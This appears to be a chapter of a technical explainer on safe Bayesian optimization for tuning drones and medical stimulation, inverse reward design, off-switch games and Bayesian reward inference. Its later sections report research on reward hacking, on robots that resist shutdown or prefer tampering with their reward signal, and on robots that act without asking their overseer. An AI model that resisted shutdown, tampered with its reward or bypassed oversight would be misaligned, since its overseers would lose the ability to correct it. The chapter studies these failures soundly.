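Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two gains, k₁ and k₂, using a grid of 10,000 combinations with both gains between −0.6 and 0.1. They deliberately included positive gains, which were certain to cause a crash.

This is a bandit problem with 10,000 actions. An agent with a separate posterior for each action would have to try nearly all of them, and many would destroy the drone. SafeOpt instead assumes that similar gains lead to similar performance, so each flight also provides evidence about nearby settings.

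### Predicting settings nobody has tried

SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, the distribution over whole functions mentioned earlier, to model f(a), the drone's performance with settings a. The model treats the values of f at any list of settings as jointly normal, so it needs only a mean for each setting and a covariance for each pair of settings. A formula called the kernel supplies the covariances. For the quadrotor this was a Matérn kernel:

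k(a, a′) = κ² × (1 + √3 d/ℓ) × exp(−√3 d/ℓ)

Here d is the distance between the two settings and κ is the standard deviation of f before any data. The length scale ℓ determines how far from a tested setting the result is still informative about f.

Suppose the agent has taken n noisy measurements, listed in y. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior for f at a new setting a is a normal distribution with

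mean: μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance: s²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(a)

K is the n × n table of covariances between the tested settings, k(a) lists the covariances between a and each tested setting, σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose there is a single gain, with κ = 1, ℓ = 0.05 and σ = 0.1. Performance below 0 is unsafe, and the first setting tested scores 1. The two formulas then reduce to μ = k/1.01 and s² = 1 − k²/1.01, where k is the covariance with the tested setting.

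| Distance from the tested setting | Covariance k | Mean μ | Standard deviation s | μ − 2s | Probability of being unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| 0.025 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.62 | −0.47 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.88 | −1.27 | 29% |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.99 | −1.84 | 44% |

The mean is above 0 at every distance, so a planner that used only the mean would consider every setting safe after one good flight. Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean limits the planner to settings within about 0.015 of the one tested.

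Suppose the agent tests the setting 0.015 from the start and scores only 0.5. The cautious planner now accepts settings up to about 0.021 away in that direction. The mean stays above 0 until about 0.06, where the model gives a 50% probability of a violation. If a separate performance measure kept improving in that direction, a planner using only the mean would go all the way to 0.06.

The variance formula doesn't include the measured scores. A score of −5 at the second setting would have moved the mean a long way, but s would be the same as after a score of 0.5. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel therefore doesn't increase when the data contradict its predictions.

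### How SafeOpt picks the next flight

Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015. The version on the quadrotor works as follows:

1. Start from a setting that the engineers know to be safe, even if it performs poorly, and measure its performance.
2. For every setting, compute the lower and upper confidence bounds, μ(a) − β × s(a) and μ(a) + β × s(a). The number β is the confidence width, which was 2 in the flights.
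3. Put a setting in the safe set if its lower bound is at or above the safety limit.
4. Within the safe set, find the potential maximizers, whose upper bounds are at least as high as the best lower bound. Any of them could still be the best setting.
5. Also find the potential expanders. These are safe settings where a result as good as the upper bound would bring at least one new setting into the safe set.
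6. From these two groups, test the setting with the widest gap between its bounds. Add the result to the data and return to step 2.

When the trials end, SafeOpt recommends the safe setting with the highest lower bound. During the trials, it uses pessimistic estimates to decide which settings are safe to try and optimistic estimates to decide which of those are worth trying. Without the safety restriction, an agent using upper confidence bounds would have started with both gains at 0.1, the corner of the grid where the model was least certain, and those gains make the drone unstable.

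The original SafeOpt also required a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply performance can change with the settings. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped it because it was one more number to choose. A longer paper, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), proves that the algorithm remains safe without the constant, although it is harder to prove that the algorithm will explore everything it safely could.

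### Thirty flights

In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one meter. The score penalized position error, speed, tilt, rotation and control effort. The safety limit was slightly below the score of the starting controller, which flew poorly but stayed stable. With a limit at or above that score, SafeOpt could not have certified any neighboring setting as safe.

In 30 trials, SafeOpt never tested a setting whose performance fell below the safety limit. The first few trials were close to the starting gains, the next ones were spread widely over the safe region, and the last ones clustered around the best gains. Berkenkamp and colleagues present the improvement as flight paths rather than a single number. The tuned controller moved the drone to its target quickly and smoothly.

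By the rule of 3, 30 trials without a violation only let us conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 10%, and even that assumes the trials are independent. The argument for safety therefore depends mostly on the theory behind the bounds.

The 2016 paper separates safety from performance because an aggressive controller can follow a path closely on average and still overshoot. With separate safety constraints and a more sophisticated controller, the algorithm again tried only safe settings, while the same search without the constraints eventually tried an unsafe one.

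Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, applied the approach in medicine. They used a variant called StageOpt to choose spinal cord stimulation patterns for a patient paralyzed in all four limbs, aiming to improve the patient's grip. StageOpt first expands the safe set and then looks for the best option inside it. Over 10 weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm tried no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its patterns clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice. But the study had only one patient, and the model assumes that the patient's response to stimulation doesn't change over time. If the patient was recovering during those weeks, some of the gain may be due to recovery.

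### What the guarantee requires

The theorem for SafeOpt says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in the run is safe, and that after enough trials the recommended setting is within a chosen margin of the best one that can be reached safely. Apart from a safe starting point, it has three main conditions. The kernel must suit the function, the noise must have a known scale and rarely produce extreme values, and the user must know a limit B on the function's complexity. A standard formula for the confidence width is then

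β = B + R × √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where R is the scale of the noise and γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have provided about f.

B is a limit on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space contains the functions that one can build by adding up copies of the kernel, centered on different settings and multiplied by weights, together with the limits of such sums. For a finite sum with weights wᵢ at settings aᵢ, the norm is

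‖f‖ = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ k(aᵢ, aⱼ))

Functions that change sharply over short distances have large norms. With the kernel from the example, a function that equals 1 at one setting and −1 at another has a norm of at least 1.4 if the settings are far apart, at least 2.0 if they are 0.05 apart, and at least 6.5 if they are 0.01 apart. A limit on the norm therefore rules out sudden drops in performance just beyond a tested setting.

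The formulas for μ and s are Bayesian, but the guarantee is frequentist. In Bayesian terms, a width of 2 gives each interval about a 95% chance of containing the true value at that setting, if f came from the prior. In the theorem, f is fixed and only the noise is random. f may be any function with a norm of at most B, even one picked by an adversary. The bounds must also hold simultaneously at every setting and after every trial.

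This usually requires β to be much larger than 2. The formula can give a width of 2 only if B is below 2. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that a constant width roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial, not over the whole run. Under the model, a setting whose lower bound lies exactly on the limit has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. If all 30 flights had used such settings and the risks had been independent, the chance of at least one violation would have been about 50%. The risk under the model was lower because many flights used settings well inside the safe set and the model's errors at nearby settings are correlated.

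### How often the customary width fails

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of set β by a rule of thumb, such as 2, 3 or 4. In simulations, they generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and 10,000 data sets for each, and gave the Gaussian process the correct kernel. With β = 2, the true function left the intervals at one or more points in 27% of the data sets on average, though this rate varied greatly between functions. The measurements covered only a quarter of the range over which they checked the intervals.

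A function can leave its interval without causing an unsafe trial, so they also ran the algorithms 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. The last column gives the quality of the final recommendation, where 0% is the safety limit and 100% is the function's maximum.

| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average over functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
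|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, β computed with B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, β computed with B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, β computed with B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The second row shows the difference between Bayesian and frequentist coverage. Averaged over the 100 functions, as a Bayesian would average over a prior, the failure rate met the target of at most 1%. But an engineer has only one machine, and if its performance followed the worst of these functions, more than one run in eight would be unsafe.

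Fiedler and colleagues' first remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, computes β from theory with a tighter formula than the one above. It had no violations when they supplied the true norm, but they know of no way to derive a limit on the norm from what engineers normally know about a machine. Guessing high doesn't solve the problem, because two thirds of the runs never started when B was twice the true value.

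### Taking safety away from the posterior

Their second remedy, LoSBO, doesn't use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. The user provides a limit L on how steeply f can change and a limit E on the size of the noise. After measuring y at one setting, LoSBO adds any setting at distance d for which

y − E − L × d ≥ safety limit

If y = 1, E = 0.1, L = 20 and the safety limit is 0, every setting within 0.045 of the tested one is safe, because the true value at the tested setting is at least y − E and can't fall by more than L × d over a distance d. If the bounds E and L are both correct, every trial is certain to be safe, rather than just probably safe. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to test, so a poor kernel or a width that is too small can waste trials but cannot cause a violation.

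LoSBO also outperformed SafeOpt even when SafeOpt was given the correct norm, because LoSBO could explore with β = 2 without risking safety. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. They also have no proof that LoSBO will explore everything it safely could.

Researchers disagree about whether L is easier to know than B. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating an RKHS norm. Its method deliberately overestimates the norm from data and comes with a proof of safety. *PACSBO* (2024) also estimates the norm from data. By contrast, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that SafeOpt cannot currently be made safe in practice as long as its safety depends on a numerical bound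 on the norm.

LoSBO is easier to justify when engineers understand the machine, because a slope limit has a physical meaning and they can check it against a simulation or a sensitivity analysis. Few engineers could say whether a norm of 10 is plausible. But if they know too little to set a slope limit, LoSBO's safety guarantee is only as reliable as their guess. Estimating the limit from test flights doesn't help, because those flights would also have to be safe.

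### Noise that varies or has heavy tails

The usual proofs also assume that the noise is equally strong at every setting and rarely extreme. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, point out that the noise in real tuning often depends on the setting, and that radar and lidar measurements and network delays can produce extreme values more often than the proofs allow. Their algorithm instead draws many samples from a model of the noise before each update and uses the largest absolute value as its noise limit. For a single measured quantity, 508 samples are enough on the first trial to have at least 99% confidence that new noise will exceed the limit no more than 1% of the time. To keep that confidence over the whole run, the number of samples rises to 1,185 by trial 30.

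The same method works for many kinds of noise, including heavy-tailed noise that changes with the setting. This generality makes the method conservative, because the confidence width adds up the noise limits from all trials and so grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials. Tokmak and colleagues tested the method on artificial functions and a simulated robot arm. The method removes one condition of the original theorem, but the user must be able to sample from the true noise distribution, and the proof still assumes a known RKHS norm.

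### Choosing the kernel

The length scale ℓ affects how far SafeOpt moves from settings it has already tested. In the one-gain example, quadrupling ℓ widens the range of settings considered safe after the first flight from 0.015 to 0.06, without any new evidence. Fiedler and colleagues tried the same error on simulated functions, and roughly one run in ten became unsafe. (They give 12.6% for all runs and 9.4% for the worst function, which can't both be right.) With the correct length scale, using the wrong type of kernel barely affected performance.

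Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the length scale ℓ at 0.05 before the first flight. They did not fit it to the data as it arrived because SafeOpt chooses its own data, and fitting the kernel to such data can produce intervals that miss the true function. They consider short length scales and large variances the conservative choice, although these settings require more trials.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed kernels are now common, but that it is often unclear how to choose one for a truly unknown function. It cites a 2019 study that reported safety violations caused by a badly chosen kernel. Constant widths of 2 or 3 are also still the norm.

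### More than a few settings

SafeOpt checks every combination of gains on a grid. With 100 values for each gain, two gains give 10,000 combinations, and four would give 100 million. Fiedler and colleagues consider grids impractical for more than about three parameters.

Another variant, LoS-GP-UCB, avoids the grid. LoSBO's rule counts a ball of settings around each measurement as safe, so the algorithm can search each ball separately, climbing from several starting points toward the highest upper confidence bound. This makes the computation manageable, but the number of trials needed to learn about a large space is still a problem. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimization to tune real hardware, with or without safety constraints, and the vast majority tuned fewer than 10 parameters. For agents with far more parameters, ActSafe and similar methods learn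 a model of the environment instead.

### Safe settings out of reach

Even if all its assumptions hold, SafeOpt can miss the best safe setting. It expands the safe set outward from the starting point, and the expansion stops where performance falls to the limit. If another safe region lies beyond an unsafe gap, SafeOpt has no data near it. The lower bound there stays close to its value before any flights, which is −2 in the example, and no number of flights on the near side of the gap will raise it to the limit. This is why the theorem guarantees only the best setting that can be reached safely.

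*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) avoids this limitation by allowing the robot to abandon a trial, whereas SafeOpt assumes that every trial runs to the end. GoSafe first learns the positions and speeds from which a backup controller can still recover the robot. It can then try a setting from an unexplored region and switch to the backup if the robot reaches the edge of the recoverable states. If the trial succeeds, GoSafe has found a new safe region and explores it in the usual way. Baumann and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions about how the robot moves, GoSafe finds the best safe setting overall with a high probability of avoiding any failure. They also demonstrate it on a real pendulum. The method requires that the system can be observed during the trial and that harm develops slowly enough for the backup to prevent it.

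## Treating a written reward as evidence: inverse reward design

SafeOpt assumes that its score is correct. Berkenkamp and colleagues wrote a formula for good flying, and the algorithm counted every flight with a high score as good. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what a robot should do if such a formula leaves something out. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests the robot on dirt and grass and writes a reward that works well there, but she never thinks of lava, so the reward contains no penalty for it. If the robot later meets lava and takes the reward literally, it may drive into it.

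Inverse Reward Design addresses this by treating the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, given the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. That environment had no lava, so a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced exactly the same behavior there as the one she wrote. The robot therefore can't infer from her reward whether she minds lava.

### From a written reward to a posterior

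The reward for a path is w · φ, where φ lists the path's features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and w gives the weight on each feature. Alice writes proxy weights w̃, and the robot has to infer the true weights w. The model assumes that a designer is likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behavior in the training environment, as measured by the true reward:

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β × w · φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

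Here φ(w̃) is the average feature list of the paths the robot takes in training when it follows the proxy w̃. Z(w) adds up the numerator over every proxy the designer could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is a Boltzmann, or noisily rational, model of a person: mistakes are possible, but costly ones are exponentially less likely than cheap ones. With β = 0 the designer picks a proxy at random, and with a very large β she almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then gives

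P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

Suppose there are only two proxies, one that sends the robot over dirt in training and one that sends it over grass. Alice writes the first. With β = 1 and three equally likely candidates for the true reward, the posterior is:

| Candidate | True value of dirt route | True value of grass route | Probability that Alice writes the dirt proxy | Posterior |
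|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass is bad | 8 | 5 | 95.3% | 60.6% |
| Grass makes no difference | 20 | 20 | 50.0% | 31.8% |
| Grass is good | 8 | 10 | 11.9% | 7.6% |

Without Z, the middle candidate would get about 160,000 times the weight of either of the others, because it gives a high reward for everything. Z corrects for this by comparing the behavior Alice chose with the behavior she could have chosen. Even if Alice never made mistakes, the middle candidate would keep a third of the probability, since a designer who doesn't care about grass would write this proxy half the time.

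No path in training crosses lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior.

The same reasoning applies to one form of reward hacking. Suppose two sensors both detect the target and always agree in training. The training reward then depends only on the sum of their weights, so a reward that relies on the first sensor explains Alice's choice as well as one that relies on the second. If the sensors later disagree, the robot's posterior leaves it uncertain which to trust.

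### Approximating the normalizing constant

Z is hard to compute because the robot must solve a planning problem for each term, and there are usually infinitely many possible proxies. Z also differs between candidate rewards, so it doesn't cancel out of the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations.

One approximation replaces the full sum over proxies with a sum over a random sample of them. "Inverse Reward Design" reports that it helped to include the candidate reward itself in this sample. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all possible paths, raised to the power β. The posterior is then the one the robot would get from watching β demonstrations whose average features were φ(w̃). In effect, the robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's reward, treats this behavior as if Alice had demonstrated it, and infers her goals from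 it. A larger β means that the robot trusts her more as a designer and counts more of these imaginary demonstrations.

### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the two simpler conditions, the robot had a feature for each terrain type. The side-effect condition introduced lava, which the proxy had not been designed to handle. In the reward-hacking condition, the robot had two sensors whose readings agreed throughout training, but at test time lava produced the reading for grass on one and the reading for the target on the other.

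In the harder conditions, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a normal distribution that depended on the terrain. The proxy reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot received it either as a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of each cell's numbers or as weights on the output of a terrain classifier. Neither version accounted for lava.

The results appear as a bar chart without exact percentages. In the simpler conditions, the Bayesian robot reliably avoided the lava and the literal robot did not. The pattern was similar when the proxy was a linear formula, but all methods did much worse with the classifier. The classifier judged each cell separately, so there was a good chance it would mistake at least one lava cell for the target. Inference was also harder for the Bayesian robot, because it had to reason about the original 50 numbers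 from behavior planned on the classifier's output.

The researchers chose the proxies at random in the simpler conditions and by hand in the harder ones, and no human designer took part. The experiment therefore shows that the inference works when designers make the kinds of errors the model assumes.

### Worst case over a step or over a path

The robot avoids lava because it draws a set of rewards from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. If the prior for the lava weight is centered on zero, the posterior is too, so a robot that maximized expected reward instead would treat lava as neutral.

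A planner that assumes the worst sampled reward function can choose that function once for the whole path or separately at each step. Suppose one sampled function gives two cells +1 and −1, and another gives them −1 and +1. A path through both cells is worth 0 under either function, so its worst case is 0 if the planner chooses once. If the planner chooses at each step, the worst case is −2, which no single function in the sample would produce.

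The step-by-step rule is therefore more cautious than the posterior justifies, but it was substantially more robust in the experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot has a limited number of samples. Suppose a path crosses three unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled reward has an independent 10% chance of rating each terrain as dangerous. With 50 samples, there is a 98% chance that each terrain is rated dangerous by at least one sample, but only a 5% chance that at least one sample rates all three as dangerous. Without such a sample, the whole-path rule underestimates how bad the path could be.

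### Worst cases need a reference point

Worst-case planning also depends on what counts as zero, which makes no difference to a robot that maximizes expected reward. Suppose the robot has two sampled rewards and two actions:

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Action B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action A, with 10 added under reward 2 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Action B, with 10 added under reward 2 | 1 | 11 | 1 |

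Adding 10 to every action's value under reward 2 doesn't change which action that reward favors, or by how much, but it switches the worst-case choice from B to A. A designer could accidentally add such a constant by measuring a feature from a different starting point.

The robot therefore has to compare each reward with a reference. If the reference is the starting state, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. If the reference is the average behavior in training, the robot tries to reproduce what it would have done in training. The robot can also score each path relative to all the other available paths under the same reward.

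The training reference worked best in Lavaland, probably because most test maps contained a path much like those in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the best reference to vary with the situation. They chose their planning rule using preliminary comparisons on the side-effect and reward-hacking tasks, so the main results may overstate how well the same settings would work elsewhere.

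### A pot of gold looks the same as lava

Since the robot learns nothing about lava from the proxy, it would avoid any other unfamiliar thing too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold.

The method is also limited to linear rewards, so its prior may not include anything close to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue color values, probably no weighted sum of the three would describe what Alice wanted, and the posterior would be spread over rewards that were all wrong. The simple model of Alice's errors also doesn't account for a designer who makes the same mistake every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such biases to future work.

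### Asking the designer

They expected that using the posterior well would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea with an example about booking flights. Alice's assistant learns in training to buy the right flight, a $7 nonstop, but its reward has no penalty for overnight flights. Because her final reward shows only which flight she likes best, the assistant can't tell how she would rank the others. It therefore asks her to choose between two deliberately imperfect rewards, one that would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. Alice chooses the second, and the assistant learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

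The assistant picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward)

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is. The second term rules out questions that Alice could answer only by guessing. If the assistant thinks both answers are equally likely, and Alice's true reward would determine her answer, the gain is one bit. If she would toss a coin whatever her true reward, the gain is zero.

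Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flight booking with 20 features and on navigation among 20 objects. In one comparison, after about five answers, even randomly chosen small questions gave better results in new environments than full inverse reward design. Actively choosing the questions improved the results substantially.

The method inferred quadratic rewards, in which features interact, from simpler questions about linear rewards. But when the assistant wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident and still performed badly.

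The simulated designer made errors at exactly the rate the inference assumed, and in the standard tests the true reward was always among the candidates. Questions about the training environment also cannot reveal anything about a feature missing from it, so this method could not have learned about lava.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) collects environments that the robot encounters in use and asks the designer about them. The designer compares the same candidate rewards in each environment of a batch, and the robot updates its posterior after each answer. The robot plans cautiously until it has learned enough.

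| Experiment | Answers needed for near-optimal performance |
|---|---|
| Earlier method, one environment | about 50 |
| 4 batches of 5 environments, up to 5 questions each | 30 |
| 11 batches of 5 environments, 1 question each | 15 |
| 4 batches of 10 environments, up to 3 questions each | 10 |
| 6 batches of 5 environments, with new features in each batch | about 40 |

The answers in the table came from a simulated person, and Liampas used a simpler way of choosing questions than the best one available for the earlier method. Both versions might need fewer answers with better questions. In the experiment with new features, cautious planning cut the variance of the robot's reward nearly in half while the robot was still very uncertain, but it also made the reward much lower. In some cases the robot stayed near its starting point and ignored its goal, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to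 success".

### Letting a person decide

The off-switch game, described earlier, puts a number on the benefit of letting a person approve or stop an action. Suppose the robot's belief about the action's value U is a normal distribution with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 2. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, deferring is worth

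μ × P(U > 0) + σ² × (density of U at 0) = 0.69 + 0.70 = 1.40 after rounding

The person would stop the action 31% of the time, and avoiding those losses adds 0.40 to the robot's expected reward. This gain arises because the person's decision depends on U. A faulty switch that stopped the robot equally often but at random would reduce the expected reward to 0.69. If the standard deviation were 0.5, deferring to the person would add only 0.004, so even a slight delay could outweigh the benefit of asking.

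### People who make mistakes

Real people sometimes stop good actions and approve bad ones. If the person errs a fraction e of the time, regardless of the stakes, deferring is worth 1.40 − 1.79e. The robot does better by acting alone once e exceeds 22%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a noisily rational person, who approves an action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/T)). A larger T means a less reliable person. They show that with a normal belief

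gain from deferring = σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × P(person overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is what the robot gains because the person responds to U, and the second is what it would lose if the overruling were random. The formula implies that deferring is better as long as T is less than σ²/(2|μ|), which is 2 in the example. At that limit, the person makes the wrong decision 31% of the time. The robot can tolerate more mistakes than before because the person mostly makes them when little is at stake. With T = 2, the person would approve an action worth −10 less than 1% of the time.

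*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* used 1,000 simulations to compare robots that had learned someone's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons. The robot that used only the most probable preferences never deferred to the person. Robots with a posterior over the preferences sometimes deferred, and how accurately they approximated the posterior made relatively little difference. If messages between the person and the robot carry a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to someone who is always right.

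Making a robot artificially uncertain so that it defers more is a poor solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but reduces the value it produces, and the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Uncertain about the wrong thing

The argument for deferring also assumes that the robot's uncertainty accounts for its own mistakes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when it doesn't. In the paper's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips the sign of the θ term, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

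The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it expects the risky action to earn either 2 or 54. Nothing a person could tell it about θ would therefore make it choose the safe action or shut down for a reward of 0. A faulty robot and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5, more than the rest of the game can earn.

Forcing the robot to obey shutdown commands makes a positive average of 0.9 possible, unless the robot can avoid the places where the command works. Carey also considers giving the robot a bonus reward for shutting down. If the bonus is large, even a robot with the correct original reward shuts itself down. If the bonus exactly equals what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, any small benefit from avoiding the button makes the robot avoid it.

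Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. The robot would also need an incentive to keep the module, but Carey doesn't show how to guarantee one.

*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reports that a robot whose model omits something people care about can keep making mistakes indefinitely, even as it gets more data. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described games of this kind as mainly an analytical tool. He argued that the Bayesian inference then available could not track the right kinds of uncertainty in systems powerful enough to pose an existential threat, but could still reduce risks from less capable ones.

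Uncertainty about the world cannot replace uncertainty about the reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent that is unsure what state the world is in but maximizes the reward it was given. The agent can accept shutdown for a reward of 0, or tamper with its reward signal and receive more than twice the best normal reward forever. It prefers tampering, however uncertain it is about the world.

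### What the robot knows and the person doesn't

Deference can also fail when the robot and the person see different things. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a robot has code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the robot knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and stopping the code is worth 0.

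| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 running | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 running | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks without revealing the code type, the person does best by approving only when version 2 is running, for an average value of 1. The best joint policy is worth 1.75. Under it, the robot runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, so it bypasses the person in half of all cases, although both want the same thing.

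If the robot could tell the person which type of code it had, the person could approve only matching code, and asking every time would be worth 2. This works because the message contains all of the robot's information. With a more limited message, the best policy can involve less deference than with no communication.

*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent that learns human preferences will shut down when it should. Among other things, the agent must know everything the human observes, and the human must never request a shutdown when continuing would be better.

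## Inferring rewards from demonstrations and comparisons

Inverse reward design starts from a written reward, but for many tasks it is easier to demonstrate good behavior or pick the better of two attempts than to write one. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the Bayesian version, which gives a posterior over rewards.

### Why many rewards fit the same behavior

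Suppose a driver always makes a short detour to avoid a patch of grass. A penalty of 1 for crossing the grass could explain this, and so could a penalty of 10. Doubling every reward leaves the best route unchanged. A reward of zero everywhere makes all routes equally good, so it fits any driving. If the driver never came near mud, the demonstrations also fit any reward for mud. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that several rewards can fit equally well even with unlimited demonstrations. The differences matter when a robot uses the inferred reward to drive somewhere new, where avoiding grass may take a long detour or the only shortcut may be muddy.

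Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the person is noisily rational, as in the Boltzmann model from the previous section. In state s, the person takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking a and acting optimally from then on. Computing Q for one candidate reward requires solving the whole planning problem, and estimating the posterior requires doing this for thousands of candidates.

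### Comparing two attempts

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid the planning problem by using comparisons. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation or Bayesian REX, learns from recordings of video games that someone has ranked from worst to best. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(B ranked above A) = exp(β × R(B)) / [exp(β × R(A)) + exp(β × R(B))]

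R is the total reward of a recording under the candidate reward, and β expresses how reliable the rankings are.

In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball to break bricks. Suppose recording A shows 1 brick broken in 1 minute of play, and recording B shows 3 bricks broken in 3 minutes. A candidate reward function that assigns 1 per brick gives totals of 1 and 3, so with β = 1 the probability of ranking B above A is 88%. A candidate that assigns 1 per minute also gives 88%, and one that assigns both recordings the same total gives 50%. If a person ranks B higher, the brick and minute candidates become more probable relative to the third, but not relative to each other.

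The denominator has only two terms and, unlike the terms of Z in inverse reward design, neither requires planning.

### Sampling only the last layer

Bayesian REX first trains a neural network to turn each short stack of game frames into 64 numbers, called features. Without using the game score, the network learns to predict which action the player took between two frames, what happens next, how much time separates two moments and which of two recordings ranks higher. It also learns to reconstruct the image. Brown and colleagues then freeze the features φ(s) and treat only the last layer's weights w as unknown, so the reward is R(s) = w · φ(s). The total reward of a recording is w · Φ, where Φ is the sum of the features over all its frames and is calculated only once.

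To sample the weights, they use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws from a posterior without computing its normalizing constant:

1. Start with random weights w.
2. Propose new weights w′ by making a small random change to w and rescaling the result to length 1.
3. Divide the prior times the likelihood for w′ by the same product for w. P(D) cancels out of this ratio.
4. Move to w′ if the ratio is larger than a random number between 0 and 1, and otherwise stay at w. Record the current weights and return to step 2.

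In the long run, the chain visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. The weights are rescaled because doubling all of them has the same effect on the likelihood as doubling β.

Twelve recordings form 66 pairs, but each proposal takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning needed more than 10 hours on a graphics processor for one sample, so drawing 100,000 in sequence would take over a century.

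Freezing the features makes inference faster, but the posterior then ignores uncertainty about them. If the features miss something that people care about, no choice of weights can express it, yet the samples may still agree closely.

### Judging a policy by its bad cases

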